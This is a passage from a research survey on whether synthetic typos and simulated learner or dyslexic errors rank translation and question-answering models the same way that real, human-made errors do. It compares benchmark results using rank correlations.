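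Karpukhin and colleagues think their result differs from the earlier one because they included deletions and insertions. In German, training with deletions alone raised the score by 4.9 points and insertions alone by 2.5. Swaps alone raised it by 1.6 and substitutions lowered it by 0.5, much as Belinkov and Bisk had found. Removing deletions from the full mix lowered the score by 8.4 points, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions change the distances between letters, which forces the model to recognise a word even when its letters have moved.

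The two studies also trained their models on different amounts of noise. Belinkov and Bisk trained their key-error model only on misspelled words, and each sentence had the same errors throughout training. Karpukhin and colleagues left most words clean and generated new errors on every pass through the data. They did not test these differences separately, so the deletions may not explain all of the improvement.

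Their description of the misspellings is compatible with Belinkov and Bisk's, because theirs classifies errors by form and Belinkov and Bisk's by cause. A single one of the four edits could produce 66% of the German misspellings, 36% of the French and 55% of the Czech (sums computed here). Belinkov and Bisk attributed a third of their German sample to sound. An error can fit both descriptions: "Trozdem" is a phonetic error that consists of one deleted letter. A program that deletes letters at random can produce it, but would delete the other letters of the word just as often.

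Karpukhin and colleagues also split the list of human misspellings, training on one part and testing on the other. The resulting model did about as poorly as one trained on clean text. The researchers suspect that the list was too uniform to teach the model anything general. So training on random edits worked better than training on real misspellings, at least when the test misspellings weren't in the training set.

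On text from real use, however, the mix made almost no difference. MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, contains natural errors in the strict sense. Training on the four edits changed the score from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English. Reddit posts have few misspellings but many abbreviations (such as "catho" for "catholique"), new words and emoticons, and random typos do not prepare a model for those. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports gains on real noisy text with a program that imitates social media more closely. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, the program also inserts emoticons and swear words, and the study did not measure how much the spelling errors contributed.

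### Why successful training does not validate a test

Training on synthetic errors also helped search systems handle real misspelled queries and human voices, but the BERT model trained on all three kinds of error did worse than plain BERT on *NoiseQA*'s retyped questions. The amount of error in the test could explain much of this, since half of the retyped questions contain no typo. In translation, the benefit also shrinks as misspellings become rarer.

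Synthetic errors can work as training material without working as a test, because a training experiment compares a model with an improved version of itself, while a benchmark has to rank different models. Suppose practice on generated typos improves two models, A by 10 points and B by 2, on a test with generated typos. On real misspellings, A might gain 1 point and B 5. The training helps both models with real misspellings, but the synthetic test exaggerates A's gain relative to B's and can rank the two models wrongly. Karpukhin and colleagues put synthetic errors only into the training text and human misspellings only into the test text, so their results contain no synthetic ranking to compare with the ranking on real errors.

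Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic tests ranked the three German systems in the same order as real misspellings did, even though training on synthetic errors hardly helped the systems translate those misspellings.

### Twelve systems on both kinds of error

Wang, Zhang and Xing (2020) make a larger comparison in *Word Shape Matters*. They proposed a "visual embedding", which represents each letter by a compressed picture of its printed shape, so similar-looking letters get similar vectors. For each source language, they trained twelve translation systems, with and without the visual embedding, on six kinds of text: clean text, text with each of the four edits alone, and text with all four.

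The human misspellings again come from Belinkov and Bisk's sources. The synthetic score averages results over the different edits, which Wang and colleagues applied with a probability of 10%, 20% or 30%. The table shows how well each ranking predicts the ranking on human misspellings. As before, clean scores predict drops on the assumption that the system with the highest clean score loses most.

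| Kendall's tau with the ranking on human misspellings (computed here) | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, predicted from clean scores | 0.61 | −0.33 | 0.09 |
| Scores, predicted from synthetic errors at 10% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Scores, predicted from synthetic errors at 20% | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Scores, predicted from synthetic errors at 30% | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Drops, predicted from clean scores | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
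| Drops, predicted from synthetic errors at 10% | −0.06 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

For two unrelated rankings of twelve systems, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The German synthetic test therefore does help predict how systems rank by score on the human misspellings, and it does so much better than the clean test. The French synthetic test doesn't help predict that ranking, and the clean test is more accurate. In Czech, the synthetic test becomes more accurate as its error rate rises towards the rate in the human misspellings. When systems are ranked by their drop in score, the synthetic test predicts the ranking better than the clean scores only in German, and only slightly.

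The French failure comes largely from the two systems trained on clean text. At 10%, the one with visual embeddings scores highest of the twelve on synthetic errors (53.7) but second lowest on human misspellings (33.1). Without these two systems, the French tau rises to 0.47. But a developer would want to use the synthetic test to decide whether to train on noise at all, and here its results favor the wrong choice.

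Some of the French scores are odd enough to make the exact taus doubtful. The system trained on insertions with visual embeddings scores 41.5 at an error rate of 10% but 49.6 at 20%, slightly above its score on clean text. Wang and colleagues call such increases surprising.

Training on synthetic errors also helped most in French. Without visual embeddings, it raised the score on human misspellings from 28.9 to between 38.3 and 50.2, depending on which edits were used in training. Synthetic errors were therefore useful for training these systems, even though the rankings on synthetic and human errors showed almost no agreement. The results also cast doubt on the special role of deletions, since training on deletions alone produced the smallest gain of the five in French, although it produced the largest in German.

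### Large models on typos and social media posts

All these systems were small models, each trained for one pair of languages. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared one such family, OPUS, with three much larger models. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, Tower is a language model adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model from OpenAI. All are several generations old.

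The four synthetic errors were swapped letters, missing letters, doubled letters and letters replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard. Peters and Martins altered between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to predict human judgements of quality. They then fitted a straight line to the losses in score. The slope estimates how many COMET points a system would lose if every word contained an error.

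For natural errors, they used tweets that people had corrected by hand. These have no reference translations, so a related network judged how much worse the translation of the original tweet was than that of the corrected one. This gives a natural drop to set beside the synthetic one:

| Loss in points | Swaps, English to German | Key errors, English to German | Tweets, English to German | Swaps, German to English | Key errors, German to English | Tweets, German to English |
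|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 73.6 | 74.1 | 6.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 4.0 |
| NLLB | 22.5 | 26.2 | 2.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 19.4 | 28.6 | 1.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 1.3 |

OPUS loses the most and GPT-3.5 the least in both kinds of test, but the order of NLLB and Tower sometimes differs. In translation into English, Tower loses more than NLLB with all four types of synthetic error but less on tweets, so tau is 0.67 for each type. In translation from English, their order differs between the two kinds of test only for key errors, and tau is 1 for the other three types.

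The tweets alone are not enough to determine whether Tower or NLLB is more robust. Peters and Martins also measured how many words the translations of the original tweets shared with those of the corrected tweets. By that measure, Tower is less stable than NLLB from German into English, as in the synthetic tests. The disagreement between the tweet and synthetic results may therefore come from the scoring method as much as from the errors.

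The synthetic tests exaggerate the gaps between systems. From German into English, OPUS loses 15 times as much as GPT-3.5 on synthetic swaps but only three times as much on tweets (ratios computed here). This is partly because people had corrected only 9% of the words in the German tweets, and many changes in such text are to slang and abbreviations.

Peters and Martins tested translation of natural text on the Reddit posts in MTNT. GPT-3.5 comes first, followed by Tower, NLLB and OPUS, in both directions between English and French. With an error in every French word, NLLB would overtake Tower on three of the four synthetic tests (computed here from the clean scores and slopes). With fewer errors, it often would not, because Tower leads by 0.4 points on clean French text. NLLB catches up only when about 4% of the words contain a key error or 5.5% contain a swap. An estimated 2.2% of the English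 words in MTNT are misspelled. If the French posts are similar, a synthetic test at that rate would rank Tower above NLLB, the same order as on the real posts.

Whether a spelling corrector helps also depends on the error rate. When at least half of the English words contained synthetic errors, the better of two correctors raised the score of OPUS's French translations by more than 40 points. It helped NLLB and Tower less and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On the Reddit posts, both correctors lowered every system's score by more than a point, because there were few errors to fix and the correctors introduced new ones. Someone relying on the synthetic test would therefore have added a corrector to three of the four systems and made their translations of real posts worse.

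### Newer language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the same language models on translation with both generated and natural errors. Zhao and colleagues, who used only generated typos, found that models handle them better when translating from English than into it. Peters and Martins found the same pattern for Tower, but NLLB was slightly more robust to most errors when translating into English. The direction of translation can therefore change which model appears more robust.

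Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, used only real posts. They tested NLLB, Tower and two general language models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on four collections of social media and forum text. The ranking varied by collection. Without special instructions, Tower came first on three but behind Gemma on the fourth. Llama and Gemma beat NLLB on three. On the other, NLLB led the language models by up to 10 COMET points, a gap the researchers attribute to the format of many of the tweets in that collection.

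The collections also have different standards for a good translation. Translators for all four were instructed to correct spelling and grammar, but those for one also removed repeated letters and unusual capitals, while those for another kept repeated letters, translating "ouiii" as "yesss". A model that tidies up everything matches the references in the former but not the latter. Nishimwe and colleagues found that scores rose when they gave the language models each collection's translation rules. Generated typos avoid this problem because the right translation is that of the clean sentence. But if real test sets rank models differently, no synthetic test can match all their rankings.

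## Writing by people with dyslexia and by language learners

People with dyslexia and people writing in a second language often spell a word by its sound, choose the wrong word or carry over the grammar of another language. *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia* (2015), which draws on 2,654 English errors from children's texts, gives the example of "warnment" for "warning". A program that changes one or two letters at random will almost never produce "warnment" for "warning" or "won" for "one". Researchers have therefore written programs that imitate such errors, usually from lists or statistics of real mistakes. The errors are still synthetic, and only a few studies compare them with these writers' own text.

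### Dyslexic writing in four translation services

In *Lost in Translation*, Price and Wu (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft Azure cloud services on English-to-French translation.

Price and Wu made the synthetic text by adding three kinds of error to the English sentences in WMT14, a standard translation test set. The first replaces a letter with one that looks or sounds similar, rarely at the start of a word or twice in the same word. The second replaces a word with one that sounds the same. The third uses a list of about 6,000 pairs of words that people with dyslexia tend to confuse, such as "you" and "your". They focus on versions with errors in 10–20% of the words, the range that earlier research found in dyslexic writing.

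The real text consists of 170 sentences from a Reddit forum about dyslexia. Price and Wu corrected them by hand, which changed 15.3% of the words. Their program only substitutes letters and swaps whole words, so it doesn't produce some of the more severe misspellings in the real text, such as "fuwe peturs" for "few pictures".

On the unaltered WMT14 sentences, Google scored 46.9 BLEU, Azure 46.8, Amazon 45.6 and GPT-3.5 42.9. Price and Wu plot how these scores fall as synthetic errors increase. They had no human translations of the Reddit sentences, so they measured how much each system's translation of the original differed from its translation of the corrected version. They name only the most affected system, so the systems can't be ranked by score on real text and tau can't be calculated exactly.

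The systems with the largest and smallest drops still limit tau for the drop rankings. GPT-3.5 lost the least BLEU on synthetic errors, but the wording of its translations changed the most on real ones. This reverses the order of all three pairs that include GPT-3.5, so tau cannot be above 0 even if the other three pairs agree. When the systems are compared by meaning, Google and Azure lost the most on synthetic errors and Amazon lost the most on real ones. This reverses two pairs, so tau cannot be above 0.33 (both limits computed here).

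These reversals are weaker evidence than they look. A language model may reword a translation after a small change in the input without making it worse, and the method used for the Reddit sentences counts any rewording as a difference. The sample is also small, and the services may have changed between the audit in August 2024 and the collection of the Reddit sentences in February 2025.

Price and Wu say that the real sentences confirm the trends in the synthetic ones. The real sentences do confirm that errors harm all four systems, but not which system they harm most. Price and Wu also warn that their synthetic text should not replace real dyslexic text, because dyslexia affects people's writing in different ways.

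The mix of synthetic errors also affects how systems compare. Confused words (correctly spelled but wrong) harmed translations more than letter errors did in every system except Azure. Google and Azure were particularly sensitive to letter errors and often copied the misspelled word into the French. A test with only letter errors would therefore make these two look worse, relative to the others, than a test with confused words.

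Better real data will be hard to get, because many people with dyslexia proofread heavily or avoid writing, and their spelling can identify them even in anonymous text. The Reddit sentences probably contain fewer errors than people originally typed, since spellcheckers and autocorrect had already removed some.

### Error profiles from corrected writing

There are large collections of corrected essays by language learners. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, used collections in English, Czech, German and Russian to build an error generator called KaziText. It estimates a group's error profile, which is how often its writers make each of eight kinds of error: missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, wrong prefixes or suffixes, and errors in punctuation, spacing, word order and common words or phrases.

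A profile also records how unevenly the errors are spread over sentences, so the generated text contains some sentences with no errors and some with many. The groups' error rates ranged from 4.7% of words in essays by native English-speaking students to 22.1% in essays by learners of Czech.

Náplava and colleagues tested models on five kinds of task: grammatical analysis, finding names, translation from Czech into English, comparing or classifying sentences, and reading comprehension. Performance fell roughly linearly as errors increased, and different mixtures of errors produced similar curves. They concluded that the amount of error matters far more than the type.

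If so, a simple generator set to the right error rate could estimate losses fairly well. But the similar curves come from mixtures of error types, and a single type can matter a lot for a particular task. Putting all text in lower case cut F1 for finding names from 92 to 49 in English, but only from 83 to 74 in German, where ordinary nouns also have capitals. Toolkits that generate only typos would miss this weakness.

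The researchers also checked their translation results on natural errors, using 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into Reverso, a translation website, along with manual corrections and English translations. They compared a system trained on clean text, a version trained on text with KaziText errors, and the first system with a grammar corrector applied to its input.

| BLEU | Users' original text | Corrected text | Drop (computed here) |
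|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 43.3 | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Training with generated errors | 47.0 | 50.5 | 3.5 |
| Grammar corrector, then clean system | 44.1 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

The three versions rank in the same order on users' text as on generated errors, so tau is 1. Between the corrected and original text, tau is −0.33 (computed here). Ranking the versions by how much errors lower their scores almost certainly also gives the same order on users' text and generated errors, because the versions score nearly the same without errors.

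With only three systems, the match could be chance. Anyone would expect both remedies to help, but it was unclear which would help more, and the results on the generated errors showed this correctly. This is encouraging because the profiles came from writers other than Reverso's users.

### Learners' sentences in translation

In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) compared generated grammar errors with sentences that learners wrote. Where possible, they put one error into each sentence, either a wrong article, preposition, noun number or verb agreement. They took the error frequencies from corrected essays by students in Singapore. A separate test set had one missing letter per sentence. They trained twelve English-to-Spanish systems on different combinations of clean and altered text.

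For the natural test, two professional translators translated 1,501 sentences written by non-native speakers, without seeing the corrections. The researchers ran only two of the twelve systems on these sentences, one trained on clean text and the other on a mix of clean text and all five kinds of error.

The system with mixed training leads by an average of 0.5 BLEU on the five synthetic sets and by 1.1 and 0.6 on the two halves of the natural set. These leads are calculated here from the paper's tables; its text gives a lead of 1.4 on the natural sentences. The system with clean training leads on clean and corrected text. The synthetic and natural sets therefore both reverse the order found on clean text, but with only two systems, their rankings had an even chance of agreeing.

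Across the full set of systems, the ranking depends heavily on the kind of synthetic error. Seven of the systems had all the clean text in their training data, and their scores on clean text lie within 0.5 points of each other. Tau between their ranking on missing letters and their ranking on wrong noun number is −0.10 (computed here). As in Belinkov and Bisk's results, the systems trained on a given kind of error mostly do best on the test of that error. For the system trained only on clean text, a wrong singular or plural lowers the score slightly more than a missing letter does, by 3.7 points against 3.4, partly because a Spanish verb has to agree with its noun.

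*An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT* (Anastasopoulos, 2019) later tested one strong English-to-German system on about 218,500 sentences, nearly all by learners. Anastasopoulos counted how often the system translated the original and corrected versions identically. In sentences with a single error, the translations matched for 22% of errors in verb endings or agreement, but for only 6% of wrong nouns and 7% of wrong verbs. Wrong words were therefore among the hardest errors for the system, and random letter edits seldom produce them.

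### Second-language errors in prompts

Studies of large language models have mostly simulated learners' errors. In *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) added errors to the translation instruction but not to the text being translated. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three language pairs. Programs generated the spelling errors using published statistics about learners and native writers. A language model wrote the sound-based misspellings and the simplified phrasing, and the researchers edited the phrasing by hand.

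They then calculated the correlation between translation quality and the damaged prompt's similarity to the original. It was 0.77 for uniformly random letter errors, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. A high correlation means that quality fell consistently as similarity fell, though the loss may have been small. The figures still suggest that uniformly random errors are a poor substitute for a learner's awkward phrasing, which barely affected the models.

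Much of the loss came from models adding unwanted comments or answering in the wrong language, while the translations changed little. The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic errors, and the best prompt for one model could be the worst for another. Rewording the prompt could therefore change a ranking even without any spelling mistakes.

Schmidtová and colleagues plot results by model but don't tabulate them by kind of error, so tau cannot be calculated. They report that errors affected all six models to a similar degree, so any ranking of the models by how much their performance drops would be uncertain.

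Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation* (unrelated to the dyslexia audit), started with real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots. A language model translated these into English at different levels of proficiency, so the English was not written by learners. Across 34 open models, a one-point improvement in a single aspect of the prompt's English, on a four-point scale, was associated with a 0.04 to 0.14 point increase in answer quality, on a five-point scale. Spelling and punctuation mattered, but so did how well the prompt developed its ideas, which typo generators do not change. The study pools the models, so it does not show how they rank.

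The most recent work also simulates errors. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, inserted errors in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling, in proportions taken from learners' writing. When 30% of the words contained errors, all five models showed more bias on a test of gender stereotypes, but the order of the models stayed the same. The four error types make up only 37–43% of the corrections in the learner collections, so the test leaves out most learner errors.

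*Native Design Bias* (2024) used prompts written by native and non-native annotators. According to Marcuzzi and colleagues, the models' accuracy on classification tasks varied with the writer's background. A simulated version of the same prompts would allow the missing comparison between real and synthetic errors.

### Second-language English and typos together

A learner can make grammatical errors and typos in the same sentence. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on each kind of error separately and on both together. All the errors were simulated. One program rewrote standard English to resemble that of beginners with eight different first languages, and MulTypo added typos at three rates.

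Four of the six benchmarks have the tables needed to compare rankings: MMLU (multiple-choice questions about factual knowledge), MT-Bench (conversation), IFEval (following instructions) and AlpacaFarm (comparing models' answers with reference answers). For these four, the table compares the ranking on second-language English with the ranking at the highest typo rate.

| Kendall's tau (computed here) | Scores | Drops |
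|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.33 |
| MT-Bench | 1 | −0.33 |
| IFEval | 0.83 | 0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 1 | 0.67 |

The kind of error hardly changes which model scores highest, but it changes which model's score drops most. On MT-Bench, ChatGPT-5.2's score drops the least with typos and the most with second-language English, though it scores highest in both cases.

Testing one kind of error at a time also gives the wrong total. On MMLU, the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the two separate losses:

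| Drop on MMLU in points (computed here) | Second-language English | Typos | Sum | Both together | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.6 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 27.0 | 34.1 |

Some shortfall is to be expected, because a model cannot lose the same question twice. The last column assumes that typos spoil the same share of the answers that survive the second-language English as they do of answers to standard English. For the first three models, this predicts the combined loss to within half a point, so on MMLU the two kinds of error seem to act almost independently. (The paper reports a much larger shortfall for ChatGPT-5.2, 10.8 points, which does not match its own table.)

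Llama's much larger shortfall may come from a data error. Its clean score is identical to Qwen's, at 69.2. At the lowest typo rate, its score falls by 10.5 points on standard English but only about 1 point on second-language English. If the clean score is too high, all of Llama's drops are too large. Without Llama, tau between the two MMLU drop rankings falls from 0.33 to −0.33.

On open-ended tasks, second-language English and typos together can lower a model's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Second-language English alone lowers DeepSeek-V3.2's score on IFEval by only 0.6 percentage points, but when Liu and colleagues added typos, the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by an average of 6.3 points. For ChatGPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-7B, the combined loss on the same benchmark was 8.4 and 9.8 points smaller than the sum, respectively. Adding the results of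 separate tests would therefore underestimate the combined loss for some models and overestimate it for others.

The conditions are also extreme. Liu and colleagues simulated only beginners' English, to make the effect as large as possible, and the comparisons above use a typo rate of 0.7. At a rate of 0.1, typos lower the first three models' MMLU scores by at most 2 points, while second-language English lowers them by 13 to 16. Part of the larger drop could come from the rewriting program, if simplifying a technical question removes a term the answer depends on. A learner copying a question from a textbook would probably keep the term.

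## Reading passages changed by Wikipedia editors

The comparisons so far judge a synthetic test by whether it matches a natural one. But two natural tests may also rank the same models differently, and then no synthetic test can match both rankings. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) built several natural tests of reading comprehension by the same method and ran many of the same models on them, so their results can be used to check whether this happens.

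### Replacing a passage with a later revision

Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, keeps every past version of its articles. Wu and colleagues compared each revision of an article with the one before it and collected the paragraphs that editors had changed, provided both versions were longer than 500 characters. If the older version matched a test passage, they replaced it with the newer version. They left the questions and reference answers unchanged, and kept an edited passage only if it still contained the reference answers to at least one question.

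Annotators sorted a sample of these changes by the editor's purpose and found mainly copy editing (better grammar, spelling or phrasing) and elaboration (new content). Other editors updated facts, clarified, simplified or rearranged the text, and a few vandalised it. Most of the changes are therefore not errors, and an edited passage can contain fewer typos than the original.

One SQuAD passage lists business leaders who studied at the University of Chicago, and a question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. The other version adds nine names, a change no typo generator makes. Two of the added names are former chief operating officers of Goldman Sachs, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B named one of them instead of Corzine when given that version.

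### Which edits cause failures

The edits lowered scores only slightly on the ordinary test sets. Sixteen encoder models (BERT, RoBERTa and their relatives, which select an answer from the passage) lost at most 1.5% of their F1, or 3.1% when only answerable questions are counted. This distinction applies only to SQuAD 2.0, which, unlike SQuAD 1.1, includes questions that the passage does not answer.

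These averages are small, but individual answers changed in both directions, as Zhang and colleagues also found when they added irrelevant text. On SQuAD 2.0, Wu and colleagues found 384 cases in which an edit made at least one encoder model's right answer wrong, but edits also corrected some wrong answers.

The type of edit hardly predicted whether a model would fail. Copy editing, elaboration and the other types were about as common among the failures as among cases that every encoder model got right before and after the edit. Vandalism sometimes led a model to the right answer. The amount of text changed didn't predict failure either.

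The location of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases that all models got right, but in 34.5% of the failures. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found something similar in search, where typos hurt results more when they were in words that the question shared with the right passage.

Some edits might have made the question impossible to answer, so people tried to answer the questions behind 210 of the failures using only the edited passages. They found the correct answer in 86% of cases. The other 14% are doubtful evidence against the models, because the edit may have removed or changed the information needed to answer.

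### Two challenge sets

To see whether newer models make the same mistakes, Wu and colleagues built a challenge set from each version of SQuAD. They kept only questions that at least one encoder model answered correctly with one version of the passage and badly with the other. In each pair of revisions, they treated the version that produced more such failures as the original, so in some pairs the "original" is the later revision.

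The SQuAD 1.1 challenge set has 234 questions, all answerable. The SQuAD 2.0 challenge set has 442, of which 226 have no answer in the passage.

Losses on these sets are far larger. DeBERTa-large, one of the encoder models, lost 0.5% of its F1 on the ordinary SQuAD 1.1 set and 15.2% on the challenge set. Four sizes of Flan-T5, an older model that generates its answers, lost between 6% and 14%, and 22 large language models lost between 4% and 28%. Because the researchers selected questions that models had failed, these figures aren't estimates of how much a typical edit lowers scores. However, the losses vary enough across models to allow a comparison of the two rankings.

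The large models range from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, so all of them are now several generations old. Here are six of them:

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 challenge: original | Edited | Relative drop | SQuAD 2.0 challenge: original | Edited | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 85.9 | 7.8% | 80.1 | 75.1 | 6.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 90.2 | 82.9 | 8.1% | 51.4 | 49.1 | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 | 81.2 | 7.8% | 76.0 | 66.7 | 12.2% |
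| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 | 15.6% | 61.3 | 55.4 | 9.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 82.1 | 68.4 | 16.7% | 60.0 | 57.0 | 4.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.4 | 50.0 | 6.4% | 32.8 | 23.5 | 28.3% |

Falcon-7B loses the least of all 22 models on the first set and the most on the second. Gemma-7B loses the most on the first and the third least on the second. Among the four sizes of Flan-T5, the smallest loses the most on the first set and the least on the second.

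Spearman's rank correlation summarises such comparisons over all the models. It gives each model a rank on both tests and takes the difference d between its two ranks. For n models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It has the same range as Kendall's tau. It penalises a model that moves many places more heavily than several models that move one place each. These are the values for the 22 large models (computed here from the paper's table, like the other rank correlations in this section):

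| Compared between the two challenge sets | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| Scores on the original passages | 0.66 |
| Scores on the edited passages | 0.62 |
| Drops in points | −0.01 |
| Relative drops | −0.15 |

The two natural tests rank models in a moderately similar order by score, but their rankings by relative drop show no agreement. Kendall's tau shows the same pattern, at 0.47 for scores on edited passages and −0.09 for relative drops. Spearman's correlation for relative drops is −0.15, or −0.02 without Falcon-7B. Both values are within the range expected by chance, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 22 models has a standard deviation of about 0.22.

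The edits do not explain the agreement between scores. Scores on the original SQuAD 1.1 passages predict the ranking of models on the edited SQuAD 2.0 passages slightly better than scores on the edited SQuAD 1.1 passages do (0.69 against 0.62). Testing models on the edited SQuAD 1.1 passages instead of the originals would therefore not have helped someone choose a model for the edited SQuAD 2.0 passages.

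### Why the two sets disagree about losses

One explanation is that the sets are too small to rank drops reliably. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, a typical model answered about 190 questions correctly before the edits and lost 11% of them. Even if the edits never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the standard error of that model's relative drop would be about 2.3 percentage points. The relative drops of the 21 models other than Falcon-7B have a standard deviation of only 2.8 points. On the SQuAD 2.0 set, the standard error is 1.8 points and the standard deviation is 2.5.

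These figures imply reliabilities of about 0.36 and 0.48, which limit the correlation between the drops to about 0.4 (all computed here). Two tests that measured exactly the same kind of robustness could therefore produce a correlation near zero, though only occasionally. The limit is rough. Repaired answers would lower it. Wu and colleagues found that models tend to fail on the same questions, which would raise it, because chance effects shared by all models don't change their order.

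However, chance cannot explain the difference between Falcon-7B's results on the two sets. Its score fell by the equivalent of 8 correct answers out of 125 on the first set and 41 out of 145 on the second. The difference between those two shares is about five standard errors (computed here).

The unanswerable questions are a better candidate because they test whether a model still refuses to answer after an edit, which the SQuAD 1.1 set cannot measure. For example, one passage describes the people who write a report. When asked who publishes the report, Mistral 7B correctly replied that the text did not say. After an editor had only shortened and simplified the sentences, Mistral named the coordinating lead authors.

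The paper reports that all sixteen encoder models lost F1 on the answerable questions in the ordinary SQuAD 2.0 set, but ten gained slightly on the unanswerable ones. An edit that makes a model more likely to return no answer would have both effects. The total loss depends on the mix of the two kinds of question, so a different mix could rank the models differently.

Unanswerable questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The correlation between the encoder models' relative drops on the two ordinary sets is −0.39, and it is still −0.16 when only the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions are counted. With sixteen models, neither value is clearly different from zero, and drops this small are hard to rank. The researchers also trained a separate copy of each encoder model for each version of SQuAD, which adds variation.

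Selection could also affect the results, because each challenge set contains the questions that a particular group of encoder models got wrong. A large model that makes similar mistakes will lose more performance than one that makes different mistakes. The encoder models were trained separately on the two versions of SQuAD, so the mistakes that put a large model at a disadvantage may differ between the sets.

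Falcon-7B's contrast between SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0 also appears on the ordinary sets, which were not selected for failures, so selection did not create it. The model lost 0.9% on the ordinary SQuAD 1.1 set, about as much as other models, but 5.4% on the ordinary SQuAD 2.0 set, where none of the other large models tested lost more than 1.3%. The ordinary and challenge sets draw on the same articles, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but it suggests that something about the SQuAD 2.0 task makes this model fragile.

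The scoring rule may partly explain these results. Large models often reply in full sentences, so Wu and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained a reference answer anywhere. This rule is lenient towards long replies. A model that copies out half the passage will often include the answer both before and after an edit, and will look robust even if it cannot pick out the answer.

On unanswerable questions, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains one of a list of phrases such as "unanswerable". A program that always replied "unanswerable" would therefore score 51.1 on the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set, and its score would not drop when the passages were edited. That score is higher than those of 12 of the 22 models on the edited passages (computed here). A small drop on this set can therefore result from frequent refusals as well as from careful reading.

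Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task, but the paper gives them only for the encoder models. It also doesn't rank the large models on synthetic errors. It uses those errors mainly to retrain encoder models, which helps somewhat.

### More natural tests, and little more agreement

Wu and colleagues applied the same method to seven other benchmarks and tested 13 large models on them, without selecting questions that encoder models had failed. The figures below exclude two of the seven, DROP and TyDi QA, because their results changed substantially between versions of the paper. The other five are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several paragraphs) and three sets from AdversarialQA, which annotators wrote to make BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, respectively, answer incorrectly. The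 average loss ranged from 3.9% on BoolQ to 12.7% on the set written against BERT.

Across the ten pairs of the five benchmarks, the correlations between the models' relative drops range from −0.75 to 0.26 and average −0.05. Even the three AdversarialQA sets, which share a format, a scoring rule and a method of writing questions, have correlations of only −0.22, −0.19 and 0.22 with one another. Small differences between models may well explain this, since most of these models lose similar amounts on any one benchmark. Unanswerable questions and selection by the encoder models in the study can't explain the low correlations among these three sets.

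Even among tests built from edits that people really made, the size of the loss can vary widely. In a second study of edited passages, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) grouped revisions by how closely they resemble the text that models saw in training. On BoolQ, average accuracy fell by more than 30% from the most similar group to the least similar one, compared with the 3.9% average loss when Wu and colleagues replaced each passage with a neighbouring revision.

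Memorization could also change the rankings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that large models' training data may have included the test data. A model that has memorized an answer may give it whatever the edited passage contains, while another model has to rely on the passage.

Natural tests of the same questions can agree much better. In *NoiseQA*, ranking the four models by their drop in score gives the same order on retyped questions as on natural translations (tau = 1). The order on human speech differs from the order on retyped questions in only one pair (tau = 0.67). These tests share their questions and scoring rule, though RoBERTa's lead again makes agreement easier.

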